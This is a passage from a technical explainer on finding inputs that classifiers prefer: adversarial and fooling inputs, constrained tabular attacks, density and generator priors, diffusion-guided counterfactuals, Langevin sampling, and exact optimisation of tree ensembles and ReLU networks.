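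Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on networks trained on four image data sets. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network assigned 99.9% probability to some class. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two sets of small colour photographs.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, as income and debt can in principle. It doesn't apply when the search clips every column to a range, but the model can still assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. Hein and colleagues also started from noise images and searched within a small distance of each for the input that the model classified with the highest confidence, keeping every pixel in its valid range. This is close to activation maximisation from a random start.

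| Data set | Average confidence on real test images | On noise | On noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

The optimised noise received higher confidence than real images on all four data sets, although it shared no visible structure with those images. A probability close to 1 is therefore no evidence that a canonical input resembles the class.

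Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax, does not solve the problem because the gap between them still grows without limit. However, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distances from the input to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

They also trained ReLU networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most confident inputs near them. Average confidence on optimised noise fell to between 0.01 and 0.16, with almost no change in test error. Scaling an input far enough could still produce 99.9% confidence. Retraining also produces a different model, so it doesn't help an analyst who has to explain the one already in use.

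### Adversarial and fooling inputs

An adversarial example is a real input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find one. Each step moves every column by the same small amount in the direction that increases the model's error, then brings the row back within a set distance of the original. Activation maximisation also follows input gradients, but it usually starts from an average or random row and may move much farther from its starting point. If an analyst starts from a refused applicant, limits the distance and raises the score for "grant", activation maximisation is practically the same as PGD.

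When a table has many columns, such a search can add up many small effects. Suppose a linear model has 414 standardised columns with an average absolute weight of 0.1. Moving each column by 0.1 standard deviations in the direction of its weight raises the logit gap by 414 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.14, which takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. No single value looks odd, but the combination may be very unusual if, for example, it raises one gene and lowers another that normally rises with it.

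The term "fooling input" comes from image recognition, where it refers to an unrecognisable picture that a network classifies with high confidence. Pattichis and colleagues obtained such images, which look like noise, by inverting digit classifiers. The search for a fooling input doesn't have to start from a real example, and it can be identical to the search for a canonical input. Security researchers treat the result as a failure of the model, while someone who expected a representative example of the class may blame the method.

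An unrealistic input that fools a classifier is harder to spot in a table than in an image. Anyone can see that a noisy image is not a goldfish, but a reader can't tell just by looking that a row of 414 plausible-looking numbers is unrealistic.

### How often optimised rows break the rules

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adversarial attacks, separates structure constraints, which concern the type and range of single columns, from relation constraints between columns. In a table of web pages used to detect phishing, for example, a value of 0.5 in a yes-or-no column breaks a structure constraint. A page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites breaks a relation constraint, although each percentage is possible by itself.

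In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks trained on two such tables. One contains Lending Club loans and has ten rules relating its columns. The other contains network traffic, some of it from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and has 360 such rules. They compared plain PGD with three alternatives: repairing the finished rows with a mathematical solver, adding a penalty for broken rules to the gradient search, and using a gradient-free evolutionary search. The figures are percentages of the rows attacked.

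| Data | Method | Obeyed the rules and the distance limit | Fooled the network | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Plain PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD with penalty | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 |
| Loans | Evolutionary search | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Botnets | Plain PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnets | PGD, then solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnets | PGD with penalty | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
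| Botnets | Evolutionary search | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Plain PGD did not produce a single valid row from 4,000 loans and 389 botnet records. One of the loan rules explains why this is so easy to get wrong. The monthly instalment I must equal

I = L R (1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1),

where L is the amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If the search changes the rate and leaves the instalment alone, or moves both by amounts that don't match, the row is impossible. Rows that satisfy an exact equation form a thin surface in the space of all rows, and a gradient step almost always leaves it.

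Looser rules are easier to satisfy by accident. In the same study, a different attack on random forests produced valid rows for 84% of phishing addresses, but no valid rows for a table of malicious programs. A typical rule for the phishing addresses is that the host name can't be longer than the whole address. Violation rates therefore depend heavily on the table as well as the search.

On the botnet data, the solver repaired every row, but the network misclassified none of the repaired rows. The solver had searched for a valid row near the invalid one without regard to the network's output. The network was still vulnerable, since the evolutionary search found a valid row that it misclassified in all 389 cases.

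Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, improved the gradient search by adapting its step size and recomputing the columns set by formulas after every step. They counted invalid rows as failed attacks. On the loan data, the older search with a penalty left the accuracy of all five networks unchanged, at 66% to 70%. The improved search lowered it to between 0.2% and 55.5%, but had no effect on any of the five networks on the botnet data.

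In the same paper, the three researchers combined this method with the evolutionary search. They then used the combined attack in a benchmark, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). The next table shows the results for one of the benchmark's networks, TabTransformer, trained in the ordinary way. Only valid rows count against the network.

| Data | Columns | Rules relating columns | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
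|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Loans | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Malicious programs | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% |

A network can thus have serious weaknesses on rows that obey every listed rule. Among networks with ordinary training, the benchmark showed no relation between resistance to unconstrained attacks and resistance to valid ones, so a network's behaviour on impossible rows is a poor predictor of its behaviour on possible ones.

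Gradient-free methods can also produce impossible rows. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested two gradient-free attacks on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical columns. Both attacks succeeded on all 737 targeted rows, but one produced values as high as 247,739 in one-hot cells that should have been 0 or 1. When the researchers converted each finished row to valid categories and whole numbers, the attacks' success rates fell to 12% and 48%.

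Silva and colleagues also report a success rate adjusted for realism, which was 0.14% for both attacks before conversion. This rate is the original 100% multiplied by a discount for distance from the starting rows, so it depends on the discount formula they chose and is not the percentage of rows that were valid. Discounting without also searching for valid rows can make a model look more robust than it is. In the worst case, the model's overall robustness score was 73 out of 100 against the unconstrained attacks, because their successes were so heavily discounted, but only 13 against methods that produce valid rows.

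A yes-or-no count also treats a total that is wrong by a cent like one that is wrong by thousands. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) instead measures how badly a row of the loan data breaks six rules by summing the squared violations.

All these attacks alter real, valid rows, and most must also stay within a set distance of those rows. A search for a canonical input has neither safeguard, so its result is even less likely to satisfy an exact equation unless the analyst builds that equation into the search.

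A row can pass every check and still be unrealistic, such as one describing an applicant with a very high income in a very cheap town. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that gradient attacks often move rows away from the original data distribution. Its method instead searches the latent space of a generative model. On six data sets, this produced substantially fewer outliers than attacks that changed the columns directly.

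### An unrealistic row as a finding about the model

The canonical input for the bank's repayment model, (2.34, −1.87), describes the model correctly. The model gives this row a logit gap of 21, and the row shows that the model subtracts local prices from income. The class mean, (1, 0), better describes people who repay but doesn't show the subtraction. The canonical input becomes misleading when a reader mistakes its low price level for a characteristic of people who repay.

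Montavon and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of the method. When the goal is to check a model, they warn against a prior that fits the data too closely, because it could hide interesting failures. When the goal is to learn about a class the model already predicts correctly, they warn against a prior that is too weak, because the optimum may then lie far from the data and fail to represent the class.

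A failure on an unrealistic row matters if such a row can reach the model. If someone enters an annual income in cents instead of dollars, the network with one income column could approve the loan with near certainty, so the bank would have good reason to add a range check. But *TabularBench* describes systems in which monitoring software rejects any row that breaks a rule. If the bank has such software, a high score for a row with an inconsistent debt total matters little.

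The finding may also apply to only one trained network. The training data barely constrain a network's output far from any real row, so two networks with the same design and training data can differ there, as the speech classifiers of Soomro and colleagues did. An analyst with access to the training procedure can retrain the network a few times and check whether the finding recurs.

Even a stable finding at an extreme row may not hold for ordinary rows. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so the bank's repayment model subtracts prices for every applicant. In the network with one income column, an extra unit of income adds 1 to the logit gap at an income of 10, but 3 at an income of 1, where many real applicants are.

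## Keeping the search close to real data

A plain search raises the classifier's score and ignores log p(x), the term in Bayes' rule that measures how common a row is. Researchers can restore a version of this term in several ways. The mildest method penalises distance from one chosen row, while the strongest uses a generative model to produce every row.

### Penalties on distance and density

The simplest prior pulls the search towards an anchor a, a row that the analyst chooses:

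J(x) = log p(y | x) − λ Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ − aᵢ|ʳ.

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and cᵢ the weight of column i. Kıral and colleagues use penalties of this form. With r = 2, equal weights and the average row as anchor, the formula gives the squared penalty from the earlier examples. With r = 1, a column stays exactly at its anchor value unless changing it raises the log probability by more than λcᵢ per unit, so fewer columns change.

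An anchor penalty ignores correlations between columns. A density term can include them:

J(x) = log p(y | x) + β log p̂(x),

where p̂ is a density estimated from the table and β is its weight. The search needs the gradient of log p̂. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, obtain one by training a second classifier with an extra class, "noise". The noise rows are uniform random draws from a box slightly larger than the data, one for every five real rows. If this classifier is as good as possible, its logits satisfy

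z_k(x) − z_noise(x) = log p(x | k) + constant,

because the noise is equally dense everywhere in the box. The gradient of the left side is therefore the gradient of the log density of class k. Tan and colleagues use the density of the target class because the most common rows in the whole table may belong to another class. Their penalty is zero once the density passes a threshold.

They used this penalty to train a generator of counterfactual rows, then gave the rows to seven classifiers, including tree ensembles and neural networks. The table shows the average share of rows that the classifiers assigned to the target class.

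| Data | With density penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90% | 82% |
| Compas (criminal justice) | 73% | 64% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 76% | 72% |
| Blood (medicine) | 66% | 50% |

On Adult and HELOC, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs without the penalty. Agreement among classifiers is useful when the row is used to advise an applicant, but less so for studying one classifier, because a row that all seven accept is little evidence of how any one of them differs from the others.

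Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their density score is hard to scale to tables with very many columns, and that noisy labels or very unequal class sizes weaken it. They also warn that a rare row can be legitimate, because historical data may contain few people from some groups.

### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an input. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced activation maximisation in the space of these codes, known as the latent space. If G(c) is the input that the generator produces from code c, and h is the activation of the chosen unit, the search looks for

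ĉ = argmax_c [h(G(c)) − λ‖c‖].

Both networks stay fixed while back-propagation carries the gradient from the unit to the input, then through the generator to the code. A generator can still produce strange inputs from strange codes, so Nguyen and colleagues used a small penalty (λ = 0.005) and clipped each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real images. Clipping substantially improved the generated images.

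Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations inside CaffeNet, an image classifier. It gave the best images when the network under study was also CaffeNet, and worse ones the more that network's architecture differed from CaffeNet's. The researchers chose the search settings that gave the highest-quality images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

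For a table, the generator can be the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses each row into a code and reconstructs the row from it. *LeapFactual* (2025) describes two weaknesses of gradient searches over such codes. The code can mix features related to the class with unrelated ones, so changing one also changes the other, and the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the generator or classifier.

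### Guiding a diffusion model for tables

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. It generates a row by starting from noise and taking many small denoising steps. Classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient to each step, which moves the row towards the chosen class.

For numeric columns, each unguided step draws the next row from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean to

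μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x̂₀),

where s sets the strength and x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the clean row. The classifier receives this estimate because it has never trained on noisy rows.

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses a version of this step with normalised gradients, and uses Gumbel-softmax to extend guidance to categorical features. If the denoiser gives category k the probability πₖ and the classifier's gradient for that category is gₖ, the guided probabilities are proportional to πₖ exp(λgₖ). Suppose the denoiser gives renting 0.6, owning 0.3 and living with family 0.1. If the gradient is 1 for owning and 0 for the others, guidance with λ = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07.

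The next table compares this method with a plain gradient search on four data sets. The category mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of generated categories and that of real rows in the target class. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Each cell lists the diffusion result first.

| Data | Reached the target class | Category mismatch | Squared distance from original row |
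|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 99% / 60% | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.34 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 99% / 73% | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Adult | 94% / 57% | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.27 |
| Law school | 99% / 58% | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.17 |

The diffusion method reached the target class more often than the plain search and usually matched that class's categories better, but it moved the rows much farther. The plain search used a software library's default settings, so tuning might raise its success rate.

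Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, use a simpler guided step on network traffic:

x ← x − α∇L,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class plus the absolute distance from the original row. They then trained a faster version of the diffusion model, which cut the number of steps from 2,500 to 250.

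Both methods start from a noisy copy of a real row and explain the decision on that row. An analyst could produce canonical inputs instead by starting from pure noise and dropping the distance term.

### Sampling in place of a single maximum

Even with a perfect density model, the highest-scoring row may be unlike any real one. With normally distributed data, the most likely row has every column at its average, whereas real rows in a table of 414 genes have a Mahalanobis distance of about 20 from it, as noted earlier. Sampling shows this variation by drawing many rows from

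p(x) ∝ exp(−G(x) / T).

The guidance function G is low for rows the analyst wants to see, and the temperature T controls how far the samples spread. The samples are drawn from the distribution that minimises the average of G minus T times the entropy, a measure of spread. As T approaches zero, they concentrate where G is lowest. If G(x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(x) and T = 1, Bayes' rule makes the distribution equal to p(x | y), so the samples are typical members of class y.

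The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) draws such samples by adding noise to gradient descent on G. With step size η, each step works as follows.

1. Propose a new row, x̃ = x − η∇G(x) + √(2ηT) ε, where ε contains a fresh standard normal draw for each column.
2. Compute the acceptance probability,

   a = min{1, [exp(−G(x̃)/T) q(x | x̃)] / [exp(−G(x)/T) q(x̃ | x)]}.

3. Move to x̃ with probability a. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

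Here q(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x, proportional to exp(−‖x′ − x + η∇G(x)‖² / (4ηT)). Including it corrects for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. If the two densities are equal, a proposal that raises G by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 1 and a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. Without the accept-or-reject test, steps of finite size would sample from a slightly wrong distribution.

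Sampling still needs a prior or bounds on the column values. If G is only −log p(y | x) for a linear model with unbounded column values, G is close to zero over almost half the space. The integral of exp(−G/T) is then infinite, and the samples drift away without settling.

For the loan model z = x₁x₂, sampling can find both kinds of approved loan, but at a low temperature a chain of samples may stay near one of them. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, a common check, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains have similar distributions.

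### Guided Data Generation

Guided Data Generation, the method of Kıral and colleagues, uses this sampler to probe a trained model in different ways by changing G. In the table, f is the model's prediction, ℓ is a loss that is small when its two arguments agree, and R is an optional anchor penalty. The formulas are for two classes, coded 0 and 1.

| Rows the analyst wants | Guidance function G(x) |
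|---|---|
| Rows with a chosen label y′ | ℓ(f(x), y′) + R(x) |
| Rows on which two models disagree | ℓ(f(x), 1 − f₂(x)) + R(x) |
| Rows near the decision threshold α | \|f(x) − α\|ʳ |
| Rows whose label changes when the weights change slightly | Average of ℓ(f_θ(x), 1 − f(x)) over perturbed weights θ, plus R(x) |

As with masking, the analyst can also hold some columns fixed. Only the chosen-label function corresponds to a search for canonical inputs.

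Averaging over many plausible sets of weights can act as a prior too. Kıral and colleagues solve the case of linear regression exactly. If t is the desired prediction and ŷ the model's prediction, the samples have the mean

x̄ + Cov(x, ŷ) (t − ȳ) / (T + Var(ŷ)),

where x̄ is the average row and ȳ the average prediction. The mean moves along the covariance between columns and predictions, which is the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues, and not along the weights. This happens because plausible models disagree more as a row gets farther from the average in Mahalanobis distance, which raises their average error there.

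Most of the tabular experiments used the FICO data, which has 23 columns and contains the same 10,459 home-equity credit applications as HELOC. A gradient-boosted tree ensemble and a logistic regression had similar accuracies on these data, 71.8% and 70.5%. They disagreed on 5.5% of the test rows but on 90.1% of the generated rows. Compared with the test data, the generated rows had fewer total credit accounts, more months since the latest account opened, and more accounts opened in the past 12 months.

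The last two shifts are hard to reconcile, because a person whose latest account is more than a year old can't have opened any in the past 12 months. The separate column distributions do not show whether individual rows contain this contradiction, but the guidance function has no rule against it. Kıral and colleagues suggest adding constraints between columns in future work.

They also trained a neural network on the FICO data and generated 500 rows near its threshold, with an average probability of 0.525 for bad credit. In many of these rows, the first credit account was about 400 months old, and the researchers concluded that the network treats long credit histories as ambiguous. The sampler may instead have explored only part of the boundary, since many combinations of columns can give a probability near 0.5. Rows sensitive to small changes in the weights covered a wider range of recent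 credit inquiries than the rows near the threshold.

On a smaller table of house prices, a linear regression and a support vector regression gave similar predictions for the test data, but the generated rows showed that the models' predictions diverged for houses with more bathrooms and storeys.

The fourth experiment used 178 wines from three regions, each with 13 measurements. Kıral and colleagues looked for wines that a decision tree assigned to one region with certainty while a random forest remained unsure. The forest gave the 50 resulting rows average probabilities of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29 for the three regions. The tree classified them by colour intensity alone. The rows' average level of proline, an amino acid, was 1,201, compared with 520 for real wines from the region the tree chose and 1,116 for another region. The rows exposed the tree's reliance on one measurement by combining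 values that rarely occur together.

The goldfish experiment also tested a hypothesis on real data. Kıral and colleagues had generated the images, which all contained orange, by sampling in the latent space of an image autoencoder and increasing the resolution in stages so that they stayed coherent. The table shows how many of 50 real photographs per class the network, ResNet50, classified correctly after each colour change.

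| Change to the photographs | Goldfish | Snail | Cucumber | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| Greyscale | 34 | 44 | 28 | 48 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 31 | 49 |

When colour was removed, the network recognised 14 fewer goldfish but just as many zebras. Swapping green and blue, which leaves the red channel intact, reduced the number of goldfish recognised by only two. The network still recognised 34 goldfish in greyscale, so colour helps but is not essential. Because this test used real photographs, the autoencoder could not have caused the result.

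### What the classifier itself has learned

A separate generator contains information that the classifier may never have learned. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* by taking the prior from the classifier. They call a row plausible if it could come from the real distribution of the target class, p(x | y), and faithful if it could come from the distribution implied by the classifier's weights, p_θ(x | y).

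The second distribution has an energy E_θ(x | y) equal to minus the logit for class y, so rows with a high logit have a low energy and a high probability, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's account of the model implicit in the logits. Langevin steps without an accept-or-reject test draw samples from this distribution.

Their method, ECCCo, does not sample during the search itself. It minimises

L(x) + λ₁ · distance from the original row + λ₂ E_θ(x | y) + λ₃ Ω(x),

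where L is the classification loss and Ω penalises uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, ECCCo uses conformal prediction, which draws on held-out data to find the set of classes that are reasonable for a row. Ω grows when this set contains more than one class.

The researchers measure faithfulness as the average distance between a counterfactual and the rows sampled from the classifier. They measure plausibility in the same way, but with real rows of the target class. The next table gives both distances for the California Housing data. It also includes results for REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE. Some of the networks had ordinary training, and the others were joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic rows as well as classify them.

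| Networks | Method | Distance from the classifier's samples | Distance from real rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy | Plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE produced equally realistic rows for ordinary networks and joint energy models, although only the joint energy models had learned to generate realistic data. A reader could not tell from those rows which kind of model had been used. With ECCCo, the rows for the ordinary networks were much less realistic than those for the joint energy models.

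The faithfulness scores warrant some caution because ECCCo minimises the same energy that defines the samples used to judge it. The energy, like any single logit, can also change without changing the classifier's decisions. In a ReLU network, a logit can grow without limit, and when it does, the implied distribution does not exist unless the column values are bounded. In practice, ECCCo sometimes overshot when the energy term had too little regularisation.

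### How a realistic row can mislead

In the bank's repayment example, income and local prices have a correlation of 0.8, and the average person who repays is at (1, 0). The classifier is z = 5.6x₁ − 4.4x₂. For comparison, suppose a second classifier, z = 2x₁, ignores prices. The analyst maximises z under three priors:

- **Distance:** subtract the squared ordinary distance from (1, 0).
- **Density:** subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance from (1, 0), which is minus twice the log density of the repaying class, up to a constant.
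- **Generator:** search over a single number c, which a simple generator turns into the row (1 + c, 0.8c), and subtract c².

| Classifier | Distance | Density | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts prices from income | (3.8, −2.2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.8) |
| Uses income only | (2, 0) | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) |

The distance penalty gives an unrealistic row for the first classifier, but correctly shows that it favours low prices. The density penalty hides this preference because it moves the row by half of Σw instead of half of w, and multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ cancels the change in price. For the second classifier, the density penalty raises prices even though the classifier ignores them, because prices and incomes rise together in the data.

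Searching through the generator produces identical rows for the two classifiers. Raising c by 1 adds one unit of income and 0.8 units of prices, which changes the first score by 5.6 − 0.8 × 4.4, or about 2, and the second by exactly 2. An analyst who saw only the first classifier's row might conclude that this classifier favours expensive towns.

Something similar may have happened with the Lending Club data. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that the credit score dominated the classifier's decisions and the loan term mattered less. The competing methods mostly left the loan term unchanged, while the diffusion method matched the term's distribution in the target class. The paper presents this as a strength, and it makes the rows more realistic, but it also makes the loan term look more important to the classifier than it is.

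The same difficulty arises with images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a generated image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or an artefact of the optimisation, and that realism can obscure the evidence the classifier used. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) produce realistic medical counterfactuals without a classifier. Their method learns which features differ between two groups of images and swaps them, which shows that realistic changes between classes can come entirely from the data.

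### A control for the generator

An analyst can separate the classifier's influence from the generator's by running the same generator without the classifier, or with a different classifier, and comparing the results. The runs should start from the same codes or noise so that random variation does not obscure the difference.

In the density example, the row ends at (1, 0) with the classifier switched off and at (2, 0) with the repayment classifier, so comparing the two misses the repayment classifier's preference for low prices. A better comparison holds income at 2 and uses the most likely price level under the density model, which is 0.8. The repayment classifier's price level is 0.8 lower than this because of its preference for low prices. The income-only classifier's price level is exactly 0.8, so all of its rise in prices came from the prior. For the Lending Club data, the equivalent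 control would hold the credit score at its generated value and use the diffusion model to fill in the loan term.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, guided an image diffusion model with several trained classifiers and, as a control, with one whose weights were random. Five trained classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of the control images to the target class, even though the random network's gradients carry no information about that class.

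The cause was a second, robust classifier that the method used to reduce noise in the gradients. The method kept this classifier's gradient within 30 degrees of the gradient under study. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier, the share fell to between 0% and 4%. They recommend discarding any image that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class, which would have removed all of the random network's images. This filter would not catch features that the robust classifier adds to images the classifier under study accepts.

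A control can also show that a generator is flexible enough. Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator and trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The alterations were shuffling the quarters of each image, swapping colour channels and blurring. Although the generator had learned from normal photographs, the images optimised for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details. The generator had therefore not imposed normal structure and colours on everything it produced.

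Even similar classifiers can give different results, so the choice of comparison classifier matters. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) kept a network's encoder fixed and changed only its final linear layer. Counterfactual success varied much more than accuracy. A difference between two classifiers' rows therefore shows that the classifier influences the output, but the difference may come from a small shift in the decision boundary rather than reliance on different columns.

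The one-number generator never varies prices independently of income, so an analyst using it cannot tell the two bank classifiers apart by comparing outputs. The analyst can still compute each classifier's input gradient at the final row, (2, 0.8). The gradient is (5.6, −4.4) for the repayment classifier and (2, 0) for the income-only one, and it does not depend on which generator produced the row.

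## Finding preferred inputs for trees and other models without gradients

Most of the searches described so far follow the input gradient. They fail on tree ensembles, one of the most common kinds of model for tables, because the gradient of a tree ensemble is zero almost everywhere. Other searches can find its preferred input, which is usually a whole range of rows.

### Why a tree ensemble has no useful gradient

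A decision tree applies a series of tests to a row, such as whether age is above 40, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed value. A tree ensemble adds or averages the values from many trees. Suppose a model that predicts high income has three trees, and each adds 1 to the score when its test is true. The tests are age above 40, age below 60 and weekly working hours above 45.

| Age | 45 hours or fewer | More than 45 hours |
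|---|---|---|
| 40 or below | 1 | 2 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 or above | 1 | 2 |

At age 35 and 40 hours, the score is 1. A small step to age 35.5 or to 40.5 hours doesn't change the score, so both derivatives are zero and gradient ascent stays at the starting row. The score changes only at the thresholds, where it jumps and has no derivative.

Every row with an age between 40 and 60 and more than 45 hours gets the highest score, 3. The preferred input is this whole box. If an analyst reports only the row (59, 80), readers may think the model favours people close to 60 who work very long hours, although (41, 46) scores just as well. The box also has no upper limit on hours, so a working week of 500 hours scores 3. Beyond the outermost threshold, a tree ensemble's score stays constant, while a ReLU network's can keep growing.

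A penalty on distance selects a single row from the box, but the model doesn't score that row above the others in the box. Suppose the analyst maximises the score minus λ times the squared distance from (35, 40). Moving age just past 40 or hours just past 45 raises the score by 1 and the penalty by 25λ. The best row is therefore the starting row when λ is above 0.04, and it jumps to just past (40, 45) when λ falls below 0.04. That point is the corner of the box nearest the starting row, but a reader could mistake it for the model's ideal age and hours.

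Real ensembles have too many boxes to check one by one. In *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, Mišić (2017) trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict red wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The trees contained 3,981 different thresholds, which could divide the input space into as many as 10²⁸ boxes.

### Exact search with integer programming

Mišić showed how to find the best box with a proof that no other box scores higher. The method describes a row by its position relative to each threshold, using variables that can only be 0 or 1. For the three trees, let

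- a = 1 if age is at most 40,
- b = 1 if age is below 60,
- c = 1 if hours are at most 45.

The score is then (1 − a) + b + (1 − c). Anyone aged 40 or below is also below 60, so a can't exceed b. The maximum is at a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which is the box found above. The solution contains no exact age because the score is the same for every age within the box.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. Let y_{t,ℓ} be 1 if the row ends in leaf ℓ of tree t, p_{t,ℓ} the value of that leaf, and λₜ the weight of the tree. The problem is to maximise

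Σₜ Σ_ℓ λₜ p_{t,ℓ} y_{t,ℓ}

subject to three kinds of constraint. The row must end in exactly one leaf of each tree. If a test is true, the row can't end in a leaf on the "false" side of that test, and vice versa. The answers to different tests must also agree with one another, as with a and b. A categorical column gets one variable per category, exactly one of which must be 1, so the search needs no relaxation and no rounding.

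This is a mixed-integer program, for which general-purpose solvers exist. A solver first lets the integer variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the score. It then fixes variables one at a time and discards any branch whose upper bound is below the best score found so far. If the analyst stops the solver early, the gap between the best score and the upper bound shows how much better the true optimum could be.

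Mišić proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. Solving it for forests of 500 trees on four data sets took between 3 seconds and 19 minutes on a laptop. Adding constraints only when a proposed solution broke them cut the time for one forest from 847 seconds to 32. Another shortcut is to ignore every test below a certain depth, which gives an upper bound on the true maximum. With 100 trees on the wine data, a cutoff at depth 15 of 26 was enough to find an essentially optimal row.

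The alternative was a local search that changed one column at a time and kept the best result from ten attempts. This search can stop too early when columns interact. For example, if a tree adds 5 only when age is above 40 and hours are above 45, changing either column alone from age 35 and hours 40 gains nothing from that tree. Mišić compared the methods on 15 forests that predict the activity of drug molecules from thousands of columns. The exact method solved 13 within two hours and came within about 2% of the upper bound on the other two. The local search's best scores were 5% to 26% lower than the exact method's.

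An exact optimum can still be an unrealistic row. Mišić measured the proximity of two rows as the share of trees in which they end in the same leaf. For the optimised molecules, the closest training molecule had a proximity of 0.11 to 0.71, depending on the data set. On one data set, the solver found a molecule that shared a leaf with any training molecule in at most 1 out of 100 trees, yet its predicted activity was only about 7% below the maximum. Very different boxes can therefore score almost equally well. Proximity is a linear function of the leaf variables, so an analyst who wants a realistic row could add a constraint requiring a minimum proximity to a chosen training row.

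According to *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023), later work has extended the method with a custom solver for boosted trees, a formulation that accepts linear constraints between columns (such as requiring a total to equal the sum of its parts), and a faster approximation that uses only a sample of the trees.

### The exact optimum of a ReLU network

Integer programming also works on ReLU networks. These have gradients, but a gradient search can stop at a local maximum or start where the gradient is zero. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write the total input to each unit as a difference between two numbers that can't be negative:

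w·v + b = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

Here v contains the values from the layer below, w and b are the unit's weights and bias, and x is the unit's output. If the total input is −2, the correct solution is x = 0 and s = 2, but x = 1 and s = 3 would also satisfy the equation. A variable z that can only be 0 or 1 rules out the second solution by forcing either x or s to be zero. With one such variable per unit, the whole network can be written as a set of linear constraints.

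Fischetti and Jo used this method to maximise hidden units in a digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of eight units. Each search took less than a second. Their preliminary gradient search often failed to find any input that activated the unit.

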